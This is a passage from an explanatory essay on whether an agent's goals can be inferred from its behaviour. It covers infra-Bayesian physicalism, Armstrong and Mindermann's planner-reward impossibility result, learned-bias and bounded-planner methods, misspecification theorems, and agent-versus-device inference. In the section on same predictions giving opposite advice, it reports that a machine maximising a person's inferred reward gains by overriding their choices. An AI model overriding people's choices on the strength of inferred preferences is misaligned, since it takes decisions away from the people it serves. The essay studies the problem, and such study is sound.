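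Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) is one proposal for doing this. It drops the boundary that modellers usually draw around an agent, across which actions go out and observations come in. In their theory, a hypothesis about the world jointly describes physical states and the outputs of programs. It can include statements like "if this program outputs 'ramp', the wheels turn towards the ramp", even when nobody has yet worked out what the program outputs.

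A mathematical operation called the bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and derives which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, the world is running a program if a different output from the program would have required different physical facts. The robot's computer meets this condition because a different output would have sent the wheels another way, but the water does not, because it would have moved in the same way whatever the program's output. An agent is then a program that the world is running, and its policy is what that program outputs for every possible input. This definition supplies the counterfactuals that the physical record lacked, and nobody has to draw a boundary around the robot by hand.

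"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the theory handles uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution, but an agent inside the world is too small to hold an exact model of a world that includes itself. In this theory, a hypothesis can therefore be a set of distributions, which may leave some questions open, and each policy is judged by its worst case over the set.

In this proposal, an agent's preferences are about which programs the world runs and what they output, but the mathematics doesn't let an agent object to the mere fact that a program is running. This is a serious limitation for a theory meant to cover human values, because many people would object strongly to a simulation of someone in pain. The theory also only defines the right answer, and nobody can carry out the calculation for a real robot.

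The bridge transform also doesn't remove the need for priors. It finds programs relative to a hypothesis about physics, and an observer has to weigh many such hypotheses. Even after finding the robot's program, the observer has only its complete policy, so the policy-encoding reward fits as well as before.

The developer of an AI system usually has an easier task because they know which computer runs the model and can log what goes in and out. The boundary between the system and its environment becomes less clear when the model writes notes for its later self, calls other programs and hands work to copies of itself. If one copy acts on another's mistake, the developer has to decide whether the result was the system's choice or its bad luck.

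## Can goals be inferred when the agent's rationality is unknown?

Most of the inferences so far relied on the observer knowing how the robot turns its goal into actions. Someone watching a real AI system or a person usually has to infer this from the same behaviour they use to infer the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can determine both the goal and how the agent acts on it, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

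### Pairs of planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. The planner can turn any reward function into a policy, and the agent's policy is π = p(R). They assume that the observer knows the environment and all of π, and so can already predict everything the agent will do. The observer still has to infer p and R from π, and any pair for which p(R) = π is compatible with the behaviour.

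Suppose the robot always turns left at the fork and goes to the mail room. A rational planner with a reward of 1 for the mail room would do this. So would an anti-rational planner, which always picks the action with the lowest total reward, if the reward for the mail room were −1. More generally, let −p be the planner that does with any reward R what p would do with −R. The two minus signs cancel, so the pair (−p, −R) always gives the same policy as (p, R).

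Swapping the mail room and the charger doesn't distinguish these two robots, because both will now turn right. The same problem arises with a softmax planner. Its behaviour at the one-choice fork depends only on α multiplied by the reward gap, so a planner with α = 1 and a gap of 2.2 turns left 90 per cent of the time, as does one with α = −1 and a gap of −2.2.

Armstrong and Mindermann add three more compatible pairs, which they call degenerate. The last column of the table shows what someone who believed each explanation would do to help the robot get what it wants.

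| Planner | Reward | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for the mail room | Help it reach the mail room |
| Anti-rational | −1 for the mail room | Keep it away from the mail room |
| Indifferent: returns this policy for every reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The policy-encoding reward | Let it carry on exactly as it is |
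| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The negative of the policy-encoding reward | Stop it doing whatever it is doing |

### The no-free-lunch theorem

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner is the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward. So even knowing the complete policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

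This affects likelihood-only inference directly. If the planner is unknown, the likelihood of a reward function is

P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

and, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this has no value until someone supplies P(p), a prior over planners.

How much an observer can learn about the robot's goal depends on their prior. Suppose they think the robot is equally likely to like or dislike the mail room, by a gap of 2.2 either way, and that whichever goal it has, there is a 1 per cent chance it is anti-rational (α = −1 instead of 1). One left turn raises the probability that it likes the mail room from 0.50 to 0.89. If the robot goes on to turn left on nine trips in ten, the probability rises to 0.99 and stays there. An observer who starts with a 20 per cent chance of anti-rationality ends at 0.80, and one who starts with 50 per cent stays at 0.50.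 In each case, the final probability is one minus the prior probability that the robot is anti-rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly a helper could do if it knew nothing about the reward function. The regret of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. They use a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with corrupted reward signals. By this theorem, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible. At the one-choice fork, with rewards between −1 and 1, a helper that steers the robot left has a regret of 2 if the mail room is worth −1 and the charger is worth 1. A helper that tosses a coin has an average regret of at most 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

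This is a worst case over all reward functions, so it applies only to a helper that has no idea which of them are plausible. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, thought this part added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem and advised the authors to emphasise their result about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simple hypotheses does not solve this problem for goals, although it usually solves problems of this kind. For example, no observation rules out that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow, but we can reject the idea because it needs a complicated exception to everything seen so far.

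They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A simplicity prior based on it gives an object of complexity K a weight of 2^−K, so each extra bit halves its probability. The argument has three steps:

1. Every compatible pair contains the policy. Given a program for (p, R), we can get the policy by adding an instruction to run p on R. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
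2. Each degenerate pair needs little more than the policy. We take the shortest program for the policy and add a short wrapper, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "pay 1 for doing this". The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few bits of the simplest compatible pair.
3. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the true pair and its exact opposite have about the same complexity.

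None of this shows that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is for humans. If it is more complex, the simplicity prior will favour the wrong answer, possibly by a huge factor. For example, if the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair 1,010 and the true pair 1,100, the prior favours the degenerate pair by a factor of 2^90.

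They give three reasons. First, human biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and even with their own earlier answers. Third, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

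The first reason is weak by itself, because a person's policy already contains all their biases, and the second matters more. If sensible judges who know everything about a person's behaviour still disagree about which parts reflect goals and which are mistakes, then choosing between their answers requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain. The NeurIPS reviewer at first called the assumption strong and unjustified, but raised the paper's score after the authors explained it.

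### Same predictions, opposite advice

Scientists also face rival theories that fit all possible data, and it rarely bothers them. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can distinguish the two theories, but an engineer would build the same satellite using either one.

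Rival explanations of an agent's behaviour are not harmless in this way. All five pairs in the table will always predict the same turns, but a helper who believes the first will unlock the mail room door, while one who believes the second will lock it. The pairs also imply different actions for a better planner given the robot's reward, which matters as soon as someone builds a more capable machine to pursue the inferred goal.

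A comment on Armstrong's essay gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee but doesn't take heroin. We might think that they would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. An AI system could infer that they really want heroin and are making a mistake by abstaining, since they would probably want more if they tried it. With suitable models of human error, both inferences fit everything the person does.

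A helper that misjudged a person's goals might override the person's choices as well as give bad advice. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when a person is not fully rational, a machine that maximises the person's inferred reward gains by overriding those choices.

### How far the argument reaches

An object's complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the true pair of planner and reward function is the simplest in a language that represents it with the single character "0". They exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which steps like adding a wrapper or a minus sign cost at most c bits, for some c that seems low enough. Choosing a language that gives sensible goals short names would make the inference work, but only by building the observer's views about which goals are sensible into the language.

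Even a small c can matter, since ten bits correspond to a factor of 1,024 in prior probability. The NeurIPS reviewer asked for an upper limit on c, and the published paper doesn't give one. The size of c matters more for the degenerate pairs than for the negated one. An instruction to find the smallest number is about as short as an instruction to find the largest, so there is little reason to expect a simplicity prior to give (p, R) a higher probability than (−p, −R).

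The conjecture about complexity is also less convincing for some machines than for people. If an engineer built the robot from a route planner and a destination, the shortest program for its policy is probably that route planner run on that destination. The degenerate pairs then have to contain the same planner, and their wrappers may make them slightly longer than the true pair, in which case the simplicity prior would slightly favour the true pair. Vanessa Kosoy conjectures, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that a suitable measure of simplicity can identify an agent's goal. It is unclear whether a trained neural network has any short description in terms of a planner and a reward.

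Other kinds of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider several:

- **Penalising computing time.** The greedy planner is slow, because it has to run the policy once for every available action to find out which one earns the reward. But the indifferent planner takes no longer than the policy itself.
- **Limiting only the reward's complexity, or only the planner's.** A reward of zero is as simple as a reward can be, and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be.
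- **Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex.** This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. The robot could have an indifferent planner on the ground floor and a policy-encoding reward upstairs.

The most important restriction is that the observer sees only the policy. People's statements about their own wishes don't get around this, because speech is also behaviour, but information about the process that produces the behaviour might. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions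 are exact opposites in this hand.

If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could tell whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This only works if the variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that chance. The variables in a brain or a trained neural network have no labels, so looking inside gives us more evidence, but we also have to work out what the variables represent.

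### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner to pick out the sensible ways of splitting a policy into the two. Observations alone can't supply these assumptions. They regard the result as a case of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what someone was trying to do and where they went wrong. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity.

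Some of these assumptions are very mild. Assuming that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to make the anti-rational robot improbable, so this part of the impossibility result is less worrying than it first appears. It is harder to find assumptions precise enough to separate an agent's lesser goals from its mistakes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already described this difficulty in 2015. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He argued that even this problem was far from solved.

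If we only want a machine to do as well as a person, it can copy the person, and a more accurate model of their behaviour is always better. To do better than the person, the machine has to avoid their mistakes, so it needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Predicting the behaviour accurately can't provide that model. For example, our softmax robot turns right one time in ten, and a perfect model of it predicts this. A second robot that copies it will turn right just as often. It can improve on the first robot only if someone tells it that these turns are errors and not the result of a weak preference for visiting the charger.

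Existing models treat error as random noise on top of rational choice. Christiano argues that human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and that describing how those decisions fall short of rationality may be no easier than describing human behaviour as a whole. A neutral search for what the brain optimises might well return "reproductive success", which is not the goal the search was meant to find. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

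### Learning the planner from behaviour

One response is to learn the agent's biases from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) modelled the planner as a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm. They simulated six agents in small mazes. One planned optimally, and the others had biases such as overconfidence, short-sightedness or a tendency to take small rewards on the way to larger ones. They also made a noisy version of each agent, which chose actions by softmax. Because they had set the rewards, they could measure how much true reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

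The researchers first adjusted the network and the rewards together until the pair matched the behaviour, with no other assumptions. Averaged over all the agents, the inferred rewards earned 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Rohin Shah explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that a random reward should earn about zero in these mazes. Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards in place, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64 per cent for a version whose inferred rewards earned 88 per cent of the maximum. This is good evidence for Christiano's point that accurate prediction doesn't lead to the right goal.

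To infer useful rewards, Shah and colleagues had to assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes, and add one of two further assumptions. One was that the agent is close to optimal, which they built in by training the network to plan optimally before showing it any of the agent's behaviour. The other was that they knew the true rewards in some mazes, here 7,000 out of 8,000, and could learn the agent's biases from those. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that each method achieved.

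| How the observer modelled the planner | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, fixed as optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, fixed as softmax | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learned with no further assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Exact planning program | 96 | 48 | 72 |

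Learning the biases did better on average than assuming the wrong planner. But for agents without noise, the exact planning program did better still, even though most of those agents were biased and the program ignored bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecise planning hurts performance much more than learning the biases helps. Their results support this for agents without noise, but for noisy agents the exact program did far worse than the learned planners, probably because its model of the agent included too little noise.

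The near-optimal start is a normative assumption that works much like a prior. In the interview, Filan pointed out that its strength depends on incidental settings such as the length of training. Shah said that using a single neural network for all the mazes acts like a simplicity prior over planners, since such networks tend towards simple solutions. The method that earned 3 per cent had this simplicity prior too, so the result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that simplicity isn't enough to infer an agent's goals.

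In some settings, researchers can realistically treat the reward as known. Rawat and Rust describe research on players serving in a game, where we can safely assume that the server wants to win. With the reward fixed, the researchers could use the server's choices to infer what the server believed about their effects. A developer could do something similar with an AI system on tasks where its goal is clear. But this helps only if the system plans the same way on the tasks where its goal is in doubt.

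An agent's bias can even make its goal easier to infer if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a hole lies near two rewards of different sizes. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### Planners that stop thinking too soon

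Another approach is to describe the agent's limitations in advance, but more realistically than by adding noise to its actions. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it reaches a randomly chosen limit. The agent then carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer simulates many such agents with different goals and keeps the ones whose behaviour matches the real agent's.

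This lets the observer infer an agent's goal even when the agent fails to reach it. In one test, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck, because it didn't look far enough ahead to see that it should have collected two other keys first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, whereas an observer who assumes good planning might conclude that it never did. Across ten trajectories, six of which involved poor or failed plans, the method's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with a softmax planner.

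The method also worked despite some errors in the assumed planner. It ranked the possible goals using the first three quarters of each trajectory. In the gem maze, it ranked the true goal first 73 per cent of the time when the assumed planner was correct, 53 per cent when the agents gave up searching sooner than assumed, and 79 per cent when the agents were people. In a task where the agent spelled a word with lettered blocks, it did so 87 per cent of the time when the planner was correct and 73 per cent when the agents were people. Only five people took part, but the results suggest that a roughly correct planner can be good enough to infer goals.

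It was good enough partly because the researchers had limited the possible goals. The maze had three and the block task had five, all with equal priors, and each goal was to obtain or build something. Avoiding the blue gem was not one of them, so the explanation that an agent wants to avoid the gem but plans anti-rationally, which no behaviour can refute, had a prior of zero. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the finite list of goals a limitation, because people's possible goals are endless.

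### Learners and imperfect demonstrators

Two papers from 2026 make weaker assumptions about the agent's competence. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that is still learning how to get what it wants, such as someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. Their weakest assumption is that the agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks to zero over time.

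This is enough to find out which action is best. The observer guesses that the agent's latest action is the best one, and the guesses do almost as well as the agent. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can recover the sizes of the rewards for every no-regret learner. For example, a robot that is new to the building may try both rooms and then always go to the mail room, whether the mail room is worth slightly more to it than the charger or ten times as much.

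They can infer more under the stronger assumption that the agent chooses by softmax, using value estimates that approach the true values. How often the agent takes each action then shows how strongly it prefers one action to another, as at the fork. Both assumptions require the agent to get better at obtaining its reward, so they exclude an anti-rational agent from the start.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine evidence from several imperfect agents that share a goal. For each agent, the observer states an upper limit on how far it falls short of the best possible performance. The observer then keeps only the reward functions under which every agent stays within its limit.

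In their main test, agents crossed a grid with 20 hidden short cuts, and each agent knew about only one. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, so lower is better. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one agent to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it still inferred that the agents most wanted what they did most often. Kim and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a small language model on demonstrations from five simulated demonstrators, each able to use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly.

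The inference depends on the stated limits. On their scale, the shortfall can't exceed 1, so a limit of 1 rules out nothing, and a limit of 0 means assuming a perfect agent. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues admit that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually. Even correct limits leave many possible rewards, including one that assigns the same value to everything. To choose among these rewards, the observer also needs an example of behaviour that is clearly worse than the agents'.

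### Small errors in the assumed planner

All these methods will use a planner that is at least slightly wrong. Skalse argues that better psychology and machine learning can make models of behaviour more accurate, but that no realistic model will be free of error. It therefore matters whether a nearly correct planner leads to a nearly correct reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how an agent's policy may differ from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how wrong it can become, using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. A distance of 0.5 is already very large.

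If the observer knows the whole policy but has the wrong value of α, the inferred rewards have the wrong scale but still rank policies correctly. This assumes that α is positive, since a wrong sign would reverse the ranking.

Any error in the discount factor, however small, can be serious. Suppose a perfectly rational robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the mail room and nothing else, and its discount factor is 0.89. The observer thinks it is 0.90. Under the observer's model, the true reward explains the robot's behaviour no better than one that also gives 180 for reaching the charger and takes away 200 for leaving it, because 180 − 0.90 × 200 = 0. The observer may therefore infer the second reward. But with the real discount factor, a round trip to the charger is worth 180 − 0.89 × 200 = 2, so a machine that maximises this reward will go to the charger. Skalse and Abate prove that for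 any two different discount factors, however close, and any environment where actions make a difference, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. They prove the same for errors in the observer's model of how the world responds to actions.

Another theorem covers small errors in the policy itself. For any planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including softmax, two nearly identical policies can come from reward functions that are almost as far apart as possible. At the one-choice fork with α = 1, a robot that values the mail room 0.02 more than the charger turns left 50.5 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference does so 49.5 per cent of the time. A tiny error in the observed frequency is enough to mistake one robot for the other. This example is less worrying than the theorem sounds, since both robots are almost indifferent.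 If a robot turns left nine times in ten, a small error in that frequency only slightly changes the estimated difference in value between the two destinations.

These theorems show what can go wrong in the worst case, but not how often it will. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, assuming that every agent used a softmax planner still earned 80 per cent of the maximum reward, although only one of the twelve did. The discount example also needed a strange reward function, with large positive and negative rewards that almost cancel. An observer who gives such functions a low prior probability will rarely infer one. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest that limiting the set of allowed reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still includes the true one.

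## How can an observer tell a goal from a mere mechanism?

The methods so far mostly assume that the robot has a goal, but a robot that turns left at every fork may just have a mechanism that makes it turn left. An observer who considers only hypotheses in which the robot has a goal will conclude that it has one, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses considered. The observer therefore also needs hypotheses in which the robot has no goal, and a way to weigh them against the others.

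The philosopher Daniel Dennett described this as a choice between stances, which are strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. Someone taking the design stance assumes it will work as its designer intended. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what serves its desires, given its beliefs. In Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals to something if doing so helps us predict it.

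*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, which supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, uses a network to propose moves. The network only reacts to the current position, but saying that it wants to win is much easier than describing it mechanically, which would take a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

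In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) accepts that calculators and compilers have no goals of their own, but argues that the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure a system's goals and beliefs, or to show that it has none.

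*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if we accept Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of describing a system as having goals is good evidence that it really is an intentional agent. A critic who rejects the criterion can still say that the goals are a useful fiction and the system is only a mechanism. An observer who mainly wants to predict the system can leave that dispute open and ask how much better they can predict its behaviour from a goal than from a mechanism.

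### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the physical and intentional stances into two hypotheses and compare them using Bayes' rule. A device is a rule that goes directly from what has happened so far to a probability for each possible next action. An agent is a goal combined with a planner. The observer doesn't know which device or which goal it might be, so each hypothesis is a mixture, a weighted average over many possibilities:

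M_d = sum over all devices d of w_d × P(actions | d)

M_g = sum over all goals u of w_u × P(actions | u)

The weights w_d and w_u are priors, and each set adds up to 1. The probabilities also take into account what the system observed before each action. Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

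For example, suppose our robot makes a mistake one time in ten, whether it is a device or an agent. A device is built to turn either left or right, and an agent is heading for either the mail room or the charger. The observer considers the two possibilities in each pair equally likely. With the mail room on the left, the robot turns left ten times in a row. This is equally likely whether the robot is a device or an agent, so the probability that it is an agent is still 0.5. The observer then swaps the rooms, and the robot turns right. An agent heading for the mail room would do this nine times in ten, and a device built to turn left only one time in ten, so the probability that the robot is an agent rises to 0.9.

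This result depends on which devices the observer considered. A device built to turn towards the door marked "MAIL" would behave like an agent heading for the mail room, as long as the sign moves with the room. The observer could tell the two apart by moving only the sign, but a more elaborate device could still behave like the agent. When the device and goal hypotheses predict the same behaviour, the observer's conclusion depends on their prior weights.

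### Testing the method on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's moves themselves, so they could produce any kind of behaviour.

In these tests, a device's next move depends only on the type of cell in front of it and its last move. With six types of cell and four moves, there are 24 situations, and the device can have any habit in each. An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The agent usually takes a best action for its goal, and the calculation averages over all possible error rates.

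The table gives each path's negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the mixture assigned to the observed moves. Lower values are better, and a difference of x corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e^x.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
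| Reaching a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 with one fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |

The circling favours a device by more than 250 million to 1, and the straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still favours an agent by about 98,000 to 1, because the balloon is hard to reach without aiming for it.

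For the random path, the method gives a device a probability of 0.92. But predicting each of the four moves with probability 1/4 would have scored 138.6, which is better than either mixture. The method only compares two explanations, so it can give one a high probability even when both are bad.

In the last row, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, this path favours a device by about a trillion to 1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the same path favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to 1.

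This reversal came from a change in the prior over goals. A prior that allows only fixed goals gives zero probability to any change of goal, so the agent mixture has to treat half the path as a series of mistakes. The new prior seems more reasonable, and it doesn't make every path easy to explain, since each change of goal lowers the probability of the explanation. But Orseau and colleagues made only the agents more flexible, and a device that could also change its habits partway through might have done better than 64.5.

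### Which prior over goals do people use?

The idea that an agent may change its goal came from a study of how people interpret behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animated dots moving through simple mazes and compared their judgements with those of Bayesian models. All the models used a softmax planner but had different priors over goals. One assumed a single fixed goal, one allowed the goal to change, and one allowed a subgoal on the way to the final goal. A simpler rule used only the dot's latest move.

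In the first experiment, 16 people judged which of three marked places a dot was heading for. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the dot went around the wall, people thought it less likely to be heading for a place it could have reached sooner through the gap. If it then turned towards that place, they quickly changed their answer, and the model with changing goals did the same.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw a dot take one or more routes and predicted which way it would go from a new starting point. The table shows how well each model's answers correlated with people's.

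| Prior over goals | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No prior did best in all three. The prior that allowed goals to change explained paths well but predicted new ones badly, because a model that attributes every detour to a change of goal also predicts more changes. A dot that repeatedly detoured through the same spot probably had a subgoal there, and people predicted that it would do so again. Baker and colleagues point out that an observer could explain any path perfectly by adding enough subgoals. Their model avoids this by giving complex goals a lower prior, so it infers a subgoal only when the detour is too large or too regular to be chance.

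They also checked which prior best explained the dots' paths, ignoring what people had said about them. In each experiment, this was also the prior that best matched people's judgements. In the third, for example, the log likelihood of the paths was −236.5 with subgoals and −294.3 with changing goals. This suggests that people may use the behaviour they see to learn what kinds of goal to expect, and an observer of an AI system could do the same. But the observer still has to decide which kinds to consider and how probable each is at the start.

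These experiments provide little evidence about how people distinguish agents from devices, because Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens. The researchers suggest that an observer could make this distinction by adding a level to the inference. The observer would first compare models of intentional, animate and inanimate motion, then compare specific explanations within each. Orseau and colleagues' method has the same structure, with two models at the top level.

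### Simple mechanisms and fast mechanisms

In the grid, the researchers could list the devices and goals by hand. For a more general method, Orseau and colleagues suggest a simplicity prior over all computable devices, which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Goals could have a similar prior. If some computable device correctly describes the system, the device mixture will soon predict almost as well as that device.

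But programs can translate agents into devices and devices into agents. A program that contains a planner and a goal is a device that behaves exactly like an agent. If the planner takes 100 bits, the evidence for an agent can't exceed about 2^100 to 1, however long the observer watches. Similarly, a device can be turned into an agent that behaves the same way by giving it a reward that encodes its policy. If this takes only 10 extra bits, the evidence for a device can't exceed about 2^10, or 1,024, to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty for simplicity priors over planners and rewards.

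Orseau and colleagues also consider a speed prior, which gives less weight to devices that take a long time to run. This makes a device containing a slow planner improbable, so it no longer easily substitutes for an agent. But the prior doesn't penalise the agent mixture for its planning time, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal with a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ.

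Suppose a device takes 40 bits to describe, and the reward that encodes its policy takes 50. The original weights favour the device by a factor of only 2^10, which a penalty for slowness could easily outweigh. The new weights raise that factor to 2^60. But they also reduce the weight of an ordinary 50-bit goal by a factor of 2^50, so a real agent with a complicated goal is more likely to look like a device.

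Adam Shimi, a researcher who has worked on defining goal-directedness, calls this penalty ad hoc, since nothing explains why the exponent should be doubled. This seems right, because the penalty must be large enough to exclude contrived goals but small enough to keep complicated real ones, and Orseau and colleagues give no argument that doubling achieves both.

Shimi also objects that the experiments worked because the researchers picked the four goals by hand. Shimi expects that if every reward function were allowed, trivial ones, such as a constant reward, would best explain everything. The objection about hand-picked goals is fair, but the one about trivial goals is weaker. Orseau and colleagues' planner chooses at random among equally good actions, so a constant reward predicts each move with a probability of at most 1/4. It would score no better than 34.7 on the circling path, much worse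 than the device's 18.0.

Shimi also objects that the agents in the grid make errors completely at random. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is clearly trying to win, but will play many bad moves because of limited foresight and mistaken beliefs. Such a player's moves could therefore look more like a device's habits than an agent's errors.

### Goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal is to compare the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the behaviour it explains. A goal is a useful explanation if it is short and the behaviour needed to achieve it is complicated. In Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ about the environment such that

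C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g

for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by U and ζ. Here C(π′) and C(U) are the complexities of the policy and the goal. D(ζ) is the complexity of the beliefs, measured by how far they depart from a simplicity prior over environments.

For a robot in a corridor with one fork, the policy "turn left" might take 5 bits to describe and the goal "be in the mail room" 10. Turning left achieves that goal as well as any other policy, so the goal can't give the robot a positive goal-directed intelligence (g). A courier robot in a busy city is a better candidate for having a goal. Suppose its goal takes 40 bits to describe and its beliefs 60, while the simplest policy that delivers as well takes 500. Its g is then at least 500 − (40 + 60) = 400 bits.

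The definition requires every policy that does as well as the robot's to be complex, including ones the robot doesn't use. Without this condition, we could make the robot in the corridor seem highly intelligent by complicating its policy with a long series of pointless twitches. The condition prevents this because the simple policy "turn left" would still do just as well.

A reward that encodes the policy fails the test because we can recover the policy from the reward's program by adding a short instruction to take whichever action it rewards. The policy is therefore at most a few bits more complex than the reward, so g can't be much above zero. The same applies to beliefs invented to fit the behaviour, such as a belief that any other action would lead to disaster.

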